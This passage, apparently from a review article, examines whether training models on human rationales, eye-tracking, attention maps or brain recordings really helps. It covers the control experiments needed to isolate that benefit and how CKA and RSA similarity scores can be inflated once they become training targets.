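The gains are small but reliable, and shuffling the targets removes them. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple syntactic rules fail, but not on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to be difficult for models. The rationales probably helped by making BERT attend more to the premise. When Stacey and colleagues trained all 12 heads in the last layer, the share of attention on the premise rose from 23% to 51%, though training only three heads gave the best accuracy. For DeBERTa, a stronger model, accuracy on SNLI rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

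Carton and colleagues found that the benefit depends heavily on the dataset. Their basic version, which treats every marked word as equally important, did worse than plain BERT on two of the three datasets. After several changes to the method, the best version gained 3.1 points on MultiRC (questions about a passage), 1.3 on FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) and a non-significant 0.4 on the SNLI pairs. These figures may be slightly inflated because they come from the best of 72 versions for each of the first two datasets and the best of 36 for the third.

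Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, mainly tested models on data unlike their training data. They tried 18 combinations of a loss and a way of measuring which words a model relies on. None significantly improved results on data like the training data, but on other data the best combinations raised accuracy for long film reviews from 89.8% to 96.7% and the F1 score for MNLI from 46.2 to 55.3. Models also became more consistent on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning.

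These gains look large partly because the starting points were poor. Stacey and colleagues' BERT was already 72% accurate on MNLI without rationales. On the film reviews, the model without rationales had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the difference. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) repeated the comparison with 15 runs of a similar model. Training the attention weights improved the F1 score on film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, a third of the 6.3-point gain that Joshi and colleagues got with the same loss. Much of the 2.1-point gain came from fewer bad runs.

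People may not need to mark individual reviews. Joshi and colleagues also marked words automatically, using existing lists of positive and negative words. With one of the better losses, models trained this way scored 95.8% on the film reviews, compared with 95.5% for models trained with rationales specific to each review. The lists gave worse results on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as handling negation.

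Joshi and colleagues also measured how long annotation takes. Marking a rationale on a review that already had a label took 110 seconds on average, and labelling a new review took 141. They report that half an hour of marking, enough for 16 reviews, helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling. One reason is that small numbers of new labels made the model slightly worse, perhaps because the new annotators judged reviews differently from the original ones. With 48 hours available, labelling helped more than marking rationales.

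### When a rationale is enough for a person but not for a model

Carton and colleagues gave BERT only the words that people had marked as rationales. Accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68.1% to 73.9%. In one example, a long story about a birthday party contains the sentence "she has five friends", and the model correctly answers a question about how many people the girl called only when the distracting sentences are removed. Accuracy fell slightly on FEVER, from 90.2% to 89.4%, and much more on the SNLI pairs, from 89.7% to 73.9%.

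The drop occurred partly because BERT had never seen text with most of the words missing. When marking words, people also leave out context that they can fill in themselves. And sometimes a label depends on something absent from the text. If a dog catches a ball in the premise and catches it sitting down in the hypothesis, the right label is "neither" because the premise doesn't mention sitting, and no set of marked words can show this absence.

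After extra training on only the words that annotators had marked, BERT classified almost every SNLI pair correctly. Carton and colleagues don't see this as a good sign, because the annotators had received different instructions for each label, so which words they marked probably gave away the answer.

Leaving relevant words out of a rationale does more harm than including irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, human rationales lost their advantage once Carton and colleagues had randomly deleted about 40% of the marked words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. Penalizing missed words more heavily was also the most helpful of their changes. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, similarly found that for hate speech it was mostly better to use every word that any annotator had marked than only the words they all agreed on.

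### Matching attention without relying on the marked words

A model can achieve a low attention loss and still rely on the wrong words. By the last layer, the representation at each word's position contains information from the whole sentence. Lower layers could therefore copy information about "sequel" to the position of "dreadful". The last layer could then attend only to "dreadful" while the output still depended on "sequel".

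Ferreira and colleagues tested for this by training on one measure of what a model relies on and checking the others. The table shows how well each measure ranks marked words above unmarked ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and the three measures below it also reflect more than the last layer. For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues trained on rollout and forced the mismatch with the rationales to be very low.

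| | No rationales | Last-layer attention trained | Rollout forced to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Average F1 on four unseen datasets | 90.1 | 91.0 | 88.1 |

Training the last layer's attention greatly improves the match on that measure but barely changes the others, so the model still relies on mostly the same words as before. Training attention rollout to match improves every measure, but the model then does worse on unseen data. The small gain in the middle column therefore can't come from relying more on the marked words.

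This counts against the idea that rationales make a model right for the right reasons. The evidence is limited to sentiment in reviews, though, and researchers derived the "rationales" in that training set from people's ratings of individual phrases, without asking the raters to give reasons for a label. Stacey and colleagues' shuffled control shows that the content of the rationales can matter for accuracy. Perhaps rationales teach a model to recognize important words without making it depend on them.

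Kamp and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, using rationales to train the last layer's attention in four models, each with fewer than 200 million parameters, on 14 task settings. Rationales raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and setting, about as many as expected if they had no effect. The improvement was consistent across runs in only 10 combinations, five with BERT and none with GPT-Neo. The best case was BERT recognizing arguments on topics it had not trained on, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

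### What eye movements measure

When people read, their eyes stop on some words and skip others. Researchers usually compute several measures for each word:

- First fixation duration is how long the eyes rest on the word when they first land on it.
- Go-past time is the total time spent looking before the eyes move on to the right of the word.
- Total reading time adds up all the fixations on the word, including later returns.
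- The number of fixations counts the stops, and the fixation proportion is the share of readers who stop on the word at all.

These measures reflect the effort of reading a word as well as its importance. Readers can look longer at an unfamiliar name than at "dreadful", although the name has no bearing on whether the review is negative. They also take in words they don't look at directly. In English, they get useful information from as far as 3 to 4 letters to the left of the fixation and 14 to 15 to the right.

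A model can take eye-movement measures as extra input, learn to predict them during training, or use them as a target for its attention. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes early uses of each kind of measure, from classifiers for sentiment and sarcasm in 2016 to attention in paraphrasing models in 2020. Results for attention are mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kozlova and colleagues used eye-tracking data to guide language models in working out what pronouns refer to, and mostly found no improvement.

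### Gaze in reward models

Developers of chat assistants commonly train a reward model, which learns from human choices between two responses and then scores new ones. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added reading measures to the reward model's input. They had no recordings of people reading the responses, so they used existing models that predict the measures from text. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the same response as people did in two sets of human preferences, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50%.

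| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best with gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried 30 combinations of model, dataset and gaze input, and all of them beat text alone on average. The test sets are small, at 416 and 364 pairs, so each accuracy is uncertain by 2 or 3 points. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench, Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, but it started below chance and so had unusually large room to improve.

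The predicted measures are computed from the same text the reward model receives, so they add no information about the person who chose between the responses. They could still help by passing on what the predictor learned from real readers, or simply because the reward model gets extra trainable layers and a second representation of the text. A control with shuffled measures, or with a simple feature such as word length, would distinguish these explanations, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared their models only with models that used text alone.

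Lee and colleagues built on this method by spreading each token's reading time over its neighbours, to imitate how readers take in nearby words. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.) A neighbour i of token j gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

with separate widths σ for the left and right sides, which the model learns. In the best setting the widths averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. A token three places to the right then gets 69% of the weight of the token under the gaze, and one three places to the left gets less than 0.1%. The table gives accuracy on OASST1 for Llama 3 8B, with the standard deviation over six runs.

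| How reading time is spread | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 69.2% ± 4.9 |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% ± 1.2 |
| Fixed curve, wider on the right | 71.5% ± 2.3 |
| Learned curve, same width on both sides | 74.2% ± 1.9 |
| Learned curve, separate widths | 74.8% ± 1.3 |

Lee and colleagues note that the learned curve is usually wider on the right, as in human reading. But a symmetric curve does almost as well, and on HelpSteer2 the learned curve is wider on the left. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from smoothing a noisy input. The baseline already includes predicted gaze, so this experiment can't show whether gaze itself is useful.

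### Current large models

Researchers still use word-level signals in specialized models. *Less Is Moral* (2026) trains a classifier of moral language to predict which words people marked, and gives those words more weight in the classifier's representation of the text. An extra penalty favours unbroken phrases. *EyeMulator* (2025) fine-tunes models that write code, using the gaze of 27 programmers to estimate which kinds of code element deserve attention. It reports that all six models improved at completing, translating and summarizing code, with the smallest gains in summarizing.

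Written explanations have largely replaced marked words in training general-purpose language models, but they don't reliably help either. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on them. Only one, which balances a loss on the explanation against a loss on the label, consistently beat training on labels alone. Often the explanations no longer come from people. For *MUSE* (2026), a collection of scientific problems and solutions, a language model extracted the reasons for each solution from published papers. Another model, used as a judge, rated their agreement with human rationales 3.38 out of 5. These reasons are used to fine-tune models with 32 billion parameters, far more than in any of the experiments on marked words above.

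Preference data remains the main human signal in training chat assistants, and gaze has so far only supplemented it. The reward models that benefited from gaze had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old. BERT gained 0.4 points and DeBERTa only 0.1, which suggests that stronger models may benefit less from such signals. Sarch and colleagues also found that models that read charts and pictures can match human gaze more closely without becoming more accurate.

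Recorded gaze should be tested directly because, unlike predicted gaze, it can contain information about a particular reader that isn't in the text. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports that gaze contains such information when people choose between two images. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) applies the idea to language models by recording users' gaze and mouse movements. Mouse movements may be more practical because they don't require an eye tracker.

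## Checking that a gain comes from the human signal

A network that scores better after alignment training differs from its baseline in more than the human data. It has also had an extra loss on its hidden layers, and often more training, more pictures or a stronger model to imitate. Any of these can raise a score by itself. The extra loss might also just make the network's output change more smoothly, as ordinary regularizers do. To find out what the human data contributed, researchers have to train control networks that get everything except the human data.

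### What each control rules out

Suppose people mark the cow in each training picture, and training a classifier to rely on the marked regions raises its accuracy from 70% to 80%. The easiest control replaces these maps of marked regions with random maps. If accuracy still reaches 80%, the extra loss alone was enough to produce the gain. If it doesn't, the human maps may have helped only because of their typical shape (one compact region, usually near the centre), which random maps lack.

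Shuffling gives each picture the map that someone drew for a different picture. The maps keep their typical shape but no longer show where the object is. When a stand-in model supplies the targets, the strength of the control depends on what one shuffles. Shao and colleagues, who trained networks on human fMRI, used stand-ins trained on correctly matched data and gave them the wrong pictures, so the control networks still had to predict realistic brain responses. Stand-ins trained on mismatched data would have made a weaker control, because their predictions had almost no correlation with real responses.

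An inverted target contains exactly as much information as the original map, but it rewards the network for relying on everything except the part of the image people marked, such as a cow. If it helps just as much, the gain from the original map can't come from relying on that part.

Random, shuffled and inverted targets all remove correct guidance about the picture, so beating them shows only that correct guidance helps, not that it must come from people. Comparing against a non-human teacher, such as a program that outlines animals automatically, tests whether the human source matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this kind of control for AligNet, using the same teacher model without fitting it to human judgments.

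A hand-made regularizer is a rule that requires no human data, such as a penalty on large weights or a blur applied to every picture. If it works as well as the human data, the human data may still have caused the gain in the original experiment, but nobody needed to collect it.

One can express the result as the share of the gain that survives:

share = (score with human data − score with control) / (score with human data − baseline score)

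In the cow example, a control that reaches 76% leaves 40% of the gain attributable to the human signal. This share depends on the control, so the best-performing control gives the safest estimate. A control that scores below the baseline can be misleading, because its low score may only mean that bad targets hurt performance.

### Human attention maps in visual question answering

The best-known negative result concerns the gains on the VQA-CP test from HINT, Selvaraju and colleagues' method for training question-answering networks on human attention maps. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with several controls. They did the same for SCR, a similar method, taking the human cues from written explanations.

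For irrelevant cues, they replaced each region's human importance s with 1 − s. For random cues, they drew each region's importance uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or again in every pass through the data, which leaves the network nothing consistent to learn from the cues. They also designed a penalty that uses no maps and pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, toward zero. The table gives HINT's accuracy, averaged over five runs, and the last row shows the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions. VQAv2 is the ordinary dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and test, unlike in VQA-CP.

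| Cues used in training | VQA-CP, test | VQA-CP, training set | VQAv2, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| Human maps | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| Random regions, redrawn | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| No maps, penalty on all answers | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

SCR scored 49.1% on the VQA-CP test with human cues, 49.2% with irrelevant ones, and 49.1% or 49.2% with random ones. No two versions of the same method differed significantly (p ≥ 0.3).

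Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in VQA-CP's training data, and "yes" is more common in its test data. The baseline had learned to favour "no" and got only 41.1% of these questions right, which is below chance. Human maps raised this to 65.2%, and irrelevant regions raised it to 67.2%. With human maps, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on other questions.

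Anything that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" therefore raises the score, including a penalty that interferes with fitting the training data. Such interference explains why training accuracy fell by about 10 points with human maps. It also explains the 3-point loss on VQAv2, where the tendencies learned in training are still useful in the test.

The human maps slightly changed what the network relied on. The correlation between its sensitivity to each region and the human importance scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 for fixed random cues. Shrestha and colleagues counted a right answer as badly grounded if the region that influenced it most was not among the three most relevant. By this measure, 70% of HINT's right answers and 80% of SCR's were still badly grounded, and the versions with irrelevant or random cues did even worse.

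So the human maps did not cause HINT's gain. Such maps may still be useful, because a test that a crude penalty can improve by 8.8 points is badly suited to detecting better grounding. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, since a network that uses the right regions should do well on the test without losing much training accuracy.

Two later studies set up fairer tests. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined an alignment loss with three other objectives, which train the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be unsure when given only unimportant regions, and to be insensitive to the unimportant regions. On the dataset with human maps, they left out the yes/no and number questions. Accuracy on questions with a shifted distribution of answers rose from 28.8% to 31.2%, while random maps lowered it to 27.5%. A better control,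 training on pictures with random regions hidden, requires no maps and gave 29.3%. Measured against that control, the gain is 1.9 points instead of 2.4. HINT scored 27.4%, below the 28.8% baseline.

The effect was larger on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. Accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with the correct maps, while random maps gave 33.3%. But the correct maps are exact outlines of the relevant objects and don't come from people, so this result shows that correct maps help without showing that human maps do.

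Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found another reason why earlier tests may have understated the benefit. The networks in these experiments receive a list of objects that another program detected in the picture, and the relevant object is often missing. In GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. If a question is about a cow that the detector missed, a loss that favours the cow's location trains the network to rely on whatever else the detector found there.

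Reich and Schultz filled in the missing objects during training and tested on questions with complete information. HINT, which had lowered accuracy on shifted data by 1.4 points under the usual conditions, now raised it by 1.6. VisFIS's gain grew from 0.9 to 6.3 points. Even a simple loss on attention weights, which had lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, now raised it by 3.6. But these results were on GQA, where the dataset's own annotations identify the relevant objects. When Reich and Schultz repeated the experiment on a dataset with human attention maps, they found no consistent benefit, although that dataset also had much sparser annotations to fill in from. Accurate information about which objects matter can help a network, but the best evidence for human attention maps is a gain of about two points.

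### Coarse detail in brain-regularized networks

Networks trained on brain recordings resist noise and adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones. Shuffled recordings give less of this benefit or none, so it depends at least partly on using the right recordings. These may help simply by making the network rely more on a picture's low spatial frequencies, which carry its coarse layout of light and dark, than on its high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly alter fine detail, so a network that relied on the coarse layout would be harder to fool. If this is all that brain data does, blurring the input should also make networks more robust.

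Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, tested this idea on the network regularized with mouse recordings in 2019 and on another trained to predict responses in monkey V1. They found the smallest change to a picture that fooled each network and measured the frequencies in that change. They also combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, and moved the cutoff between them until the network was equally likely to name either picture. A lower cutoff means that the network relies more on coarse detail.

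| | Mouse: baseline | Mouse: regularized | Monkey: baseline | Monkey: regularized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change that fools the network (brightness levels out of 255) | 1.34 | 3.09 | 1.93 | 2.64 |
| Frequency below which half of that change lies | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Crossover in hybrid pictures | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

The mouse data shifted the network strongly toward coarse detail. The monkey data also made its network more robust, but the spatial frequencies of the attacks hardly changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is much weaker for monkeys, and suspect that monkey V1 also encodes other robust features. Mice also see less fine detail than monkeys, which probably contributes to the difference. Li and colleagues estimate that a typical neuron in mouse V1 prefers patterns with about 2.7 cycles of light and dark across the pictures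 in these experiments, compared with about 16.3 in monkey V1.

They then put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network, which made it about as robust as several networks that other researchers had trained for robustness. Those networks all relied more on coarse detail than ordinary networks do, too. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) had reported a related finding, that units in robust networks prefer frequencies more like those that neurons in macaque V1 prefer. However, too much blur made networks worse at recognizing corrupted pictures, and frequency explained robustness less well for the larger pictures in ImageNet than for small ones.

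Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, kept the loss from the 2019 mouse study but replaced the neural data with similarities computed from pixels. They treated each picture as a list of pixel values, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures. These similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the ones from the mouse study.

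Using the pixel similarities directly as targets helped against random noise and one kind of attack, but not against attacks designed on another network. Attias and colleagues then simplified the targets further:

target = 1 if the pixel similarity is above T, −1 if it is below −T, and 0 otherwise

With T = 0.8, a pair with similarity 0.9 gets a target of 1, and a pair with similarity 0.5 gets 0. The network learns to give near-duplicates similar representations and most other pairs unrelated ones. This rule did as well as the mouse data on all three tests. Both methods also failed against another attack, SimBA, which suggests that they affect the network in much the same way. Even 100 pictures were enough for a meaningful gain. Neither method comes close to the best specialized defences, but the experiment leaves little reason to record from mouse V1 for this purpose.

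The same might not hold for human data, especially from later visual areas. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao et al., May 2026) examined this using the networks guided by seven regions of the human brain. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a correlation of 0.87 with reliance on the lowest frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, and 0.98 with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles that people need for recognizing objects. Some earlier blurring experiments had left part of this middle band intact, so the band could have been responsible for their results.

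To test for causes, they trained new networks to favour particular frequency bands. Any picture is a sum of waves, and shifting those waves at random destroys the visible structure but keeps the strength of each frequency. They randomly shifted the waves outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training pictures, so that only that band remained informative in them.

Favouring the middle band made networks less robust, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further, despite the near-perfect correlation. Favouring low frequencies gave small gains at best, and favouring both bands left networks less robust than the baseline. The biased networks' similarity structure also came little or no closer to that of the human brain.

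For a direct comparison, they trained two more low-frequency networks with the same recipe as the brain-guided ones. One shifted toward low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network guided by LO, a region in the middle of the ranking. If reliance on coarse detail were the main cause of robustness, these two networks should have been more robust than all the others.

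This is good evidence that human brain data does more than shift a network toward coarse detail, but weaker evidence that the recordings are worth collecting. In the original study, the network guided by LO was more robust than those guided by V1, V2 or V4, so a frequency bias that requires no recordings did at least as well as guidance from those earlier areas. Brain data has a clear advantage only for the three regions that helped most. The 2026 study also imposed its bias through the training pictures. A blur built into the network might work better, though it makes attacks harder to evaluate.

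Shao et al. suggest that robustness depends on how well a representation separates categories. Citing earlier work, they report that copying only the coarse geometry of human representations is enough to reproduce the benefit qualitatively. If someone can write that geometry as a rule, the rule would be the next hand-made regularizer to try.

### How much of each gain survived

The table compares the main experiments. Random and shuffled targets usually remove most or all of the benefit, with HINT as the clearest exception. When the control is a good substitute, such as another model's representations, about half of the gain or less tends to remain.

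| Study and human signal | Controls | What survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrestha and colleagues, testing HINT's attention maps | Irrelevant and random regions; penalty without maps | Nothing. At most 0.2 of 8.1 points over the wrong regions, and the penalty did better |
| Ying and colleagues, attention maps | Random maps; hiding random regions | 1.9 of 2.4 points |
| Pani and colleagues, robot operators' gaze | Uniform and central targets; saliency model | The whole gain over the fixed targets; 6.3 of 14.0 points over the saliency model |
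| Sarch and colleagues, gaze while reading charts and pictures | Shuffled fixations; the same training without gaze | 1.1 of 9.8 points, and nothing after reinforcement learning |
| Fel and colleagues, importance maps | None with non-human maps | Unknown |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues, similarity judgments (AligNet) | The same teacher, not fitted to people | 12.8 of 23.0 points on coarse triplets; a small part of the gain in one-example recognition |
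| Stacey and colleagues, rationales | Shuffled rationales | The whole gain, but only 0.4 to 0.9 points; no non-human teacher |
| The 2019 mouse study, V1 recordings | Random and shuffled matrices; another network's similarities; later, pixel similarities | About half over random matrices; nothing over thresholded pixel similarities on three tests |
| Shao and colleagues, human fMRI | Untrained and shuffled targets; weight penalties; later, frequency bias | The whole gain over untrained and shuffled targets; an advantage over frequency bias for three of seven regions |
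| Moussa and colleagues, fMRI during speech | Shuffled fMRI; more audio; speech and text models as teachers | Most of the gain over shuffled fMRI; in a follow-up, nothing over a text model on two tasks |
| Kapitonova and Ball, monkey motor cortex | Shuffled and artificial signals; hand movements | Most of the gain over shuffled signals; hand movements did better in 8 of 18 comparisons |

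## What happens when a similarity score becomes the training target

Control conditions show whether the human data caused a gain, but not whether a higher similarity score still means that a network has become more like people. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers developed RSA and CKA to compare systems that hadn't been trained to score well on them. Among such systems, a high score is reasonable evidence of shared features, because shared features are the most obvious reason for two systems to have similar patterns of similarity between items. An alignment loss favours any change that raises the score, whether or not the network comes to share more features with people.

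In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment on reviews, for example, training last-layer attention on rationales improved that measure but left most of the others almost unchanged.

### A network that sees only the background

Suppose people judge four pictures by the kind of thing they show, and a network represents only background colour. Two pictures show animals on green and two show vehicles on grey. People give the animal pair and the vehicle pair a similarity of 1 and the other four pairs 0. The network produces the same matrix, so its RSA score is 1.0 and an alignment loss would not change the network.

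Now put one animal and one vehicle on each background.

| Pair | People | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal on green, animal on grey | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicle on green, vehicle on grey | 1 | 0 |
| Animal on green, vehicle on green | 0 | 1 |
| Animal on grey, vehicle on grey | 0 | 1 |
| Animal on green, vehicle on grey | 0 | 0 |
| Animal on grey, vehicle on green | 0 | 0 |

Each column averages 1/3, and no pair has a 1 in both columns. The correlation for the same network on the new pictures is therefore (0 − 6 × 1/9) / (4/3) = −0.5.

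Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built real networks of this kind. They took pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each one, positioned according to the picture's category. Networks trained on these pictures relied entirely on the patch, and their accuracy fell to about chance without it. When categories with similar responses in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex had patches close together, the networks, tested with the patches present, matched the monkeys' similarity matrix as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The score was much lower when the patch positions were unrelated to the monkeys' responses.

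Because copying the brain's similarities into the patch positions may seem contrived, Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment using only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. They put the patches for faces near those for bodies, and all the patches for living things far from those for objects. That was enough to match human brain responses as well as a normal network did. Many real features probably follow the same hierarchy, since cats and dogs resemble each other more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as shape.

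Training with a similarity score has almost the same problem. On pictures with such a confound, an alignment loss would be about as low for the patch network as for the normal one, so it would not favor the normal one. However, the researchers added these confounds deliberately, and they acknowledge that their results can't show whether similar ones explain the scores in existing studies.

According to what philosophers call holism, a view Dujmović and colleagues discuss, a representation is nothing more than its pattern of similarities, so the two networks do represent the pictures alike. Even on this view, whether the networks match depends on which pictures are used, and holism doesn't help anyone who needs the network to find a cow on a beach.

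### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Better pictures don't remove the problem, because a network can also change its score in ways that don't affect its output. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a theorem about this. Take a set of representations, copy it, and shift one group of points in the copy by a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

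ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

where S is the smaller of the two groups (shifted and unshifted), ρ is its share of the points, x runs over all the original points, and D is the effective number of dimensions. For one typical picture out of 10,000, with D = 10, the limit is about 0.0003, although the other 9,999 points are exactly where they were. The network's answers needn't change either, because the next layer can give the shifted direction a weight of zero.

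Davari and colleagues then used CKA as a training loss. They started from a classifier with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it to reach chosen CKA values between its layers, with a second loss to preserve its outputs. Accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as dissimilar as possible. They also made the chart of CKA values between layers look like a Christmas tree (85.5% accuracy) and a goblin (85.3%). In one of the manipulated networks, they found that training had moved the representations of some images from a single class far from all the others, much as in the theorem, although the loss had no term for this.

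A low score can be equally uninformative. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of layers that lead to identical outputs in the next layer but have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), where M can be arbitrarily large. With M = 10, the CKA is about 0.20. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations also lowers their CKA. An alignment loss could therefore penalize a network for differences that don't matter.

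Davari and colleagues compared layers of one network with each other, not with people, and explicitly trained the network to preserve its outputs. Ordinary alignment training has no explicit requirement to do this, but its task loss has a similar effect if the existing answers are already good. On the balanced pictures, the background-only network's CKA with people's judgments is 0. If the network adds a direction for animal versus vehicle, with nine times the variance of its background direction, its CKA rises to 9/√82, or 0.99. But if background still predicts the labels in the task data, the output layer can go on using background alone and ignore the new direction, even though that direction represents the distinction people make. An odd-one-out loss is less sensitive to outliers, since a displaced picture affects only the triplets that contain it, but the added direction would reduce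 that loss too.

Another weakness of CKA as a loss is that training computes it on small batches, which inflates the score. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with p features and n inputs, standard CKA is about p/(n + p). With 4,096 features and a batch of 256 pictures, that is 0.94. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses this bias and a version of CKA that corrects it. Real features are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller, but *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 pictures to give stable values.

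### What a nearly perfect score can leave out

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers directly, instead of training a network, to make them more similar to electrode recordings from monkeys in five datasets. During this process, they tested whether a simple classifier could recover the same information from the numbers as from the recordings, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

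In one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while the numbers still carried less information about colour versus motion than the recordings did. Plain linear regression had the same problem, and so did some versions with regularization and cross-validation. Cloos and colleagues also found no general threshold for a good score. On angular Procrustes, a measure that rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, 0.5 might be good enough for one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8. (In some cases the optimized numbers carried the information more clearly than the recordings did, which they couldn't fully explain.)

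CKA misses things because it squares variances. If one replaces the k-th principal component of a dataset with noise of the same variance, the CKA with the original is about

Σ_{i≠k} λ_i² / Σ_i λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance of component i. Suppose there are two components, with variances 10 and 1. Losing the second one completely leaves a CKA of 100/101, or 0.99. The angular Procrustes score falls to 0.73. A designer who stopped training at a CKA of 0.99 could have a network that had learned nothing about the second component, and small components can matter. The fine detail that CLIP lost under the naive transform was probably in components like this.

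The optimized numbers show what is possible under a score, but not what training will find. A real network has to compute its representations from pictures, and its task loss preserves whatever the task needs. But the human signal is meant to add distinctions that the task loss doesn't require, and only the score preserves those.

*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) makes a similar point about brains. Networks have many dimensions that each carry little variance and so barely affect variance-weighted scores. A small shared core can coexist with much that is unique to one model.

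### Different dimensions behind the same score

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, examined what underlies an overall similarity score. They used the representations of VGG-16, an image classifier, to generate 20 million odd-one-out choices of the kind people made in the THINGS experiment. They then fitted the same statistical model to both sets of choices. The model described people's choices with 68 dimensions and the network's with 70.

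The similarity matrices for people and the network had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80. Two experts rated each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related") or mixed, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks had the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP.

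Even dimensions that looked alike in people and the network differed. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice, and found that in a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network chose the same odd one out for different reasons.

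This result shows how much a network can disagree with humans despite a moderate similarity score, even before anyone optimizes that score. It isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because VGG-16 had no alignment training. Applying the method before and after alignment training would help show whether the training made a network's dimensions more human-like or only improved its answers.

### Tests that are harder to satisfy

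The simplest precaution is to train on one metric and test on another, but some pairs of metrics are nearly useless for this. Cloos and colleagues optimized two scores at once to see which combinations were possible. In the dataset they examined, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Procrustes is therefore an informative test of a network trained on CKA, while CKA is a poor test of one trained on Procrustes. Another option is to test how well brain responses predict the network's responses, since a high score is harder to achieve in that direction than when the network predicts the brain.

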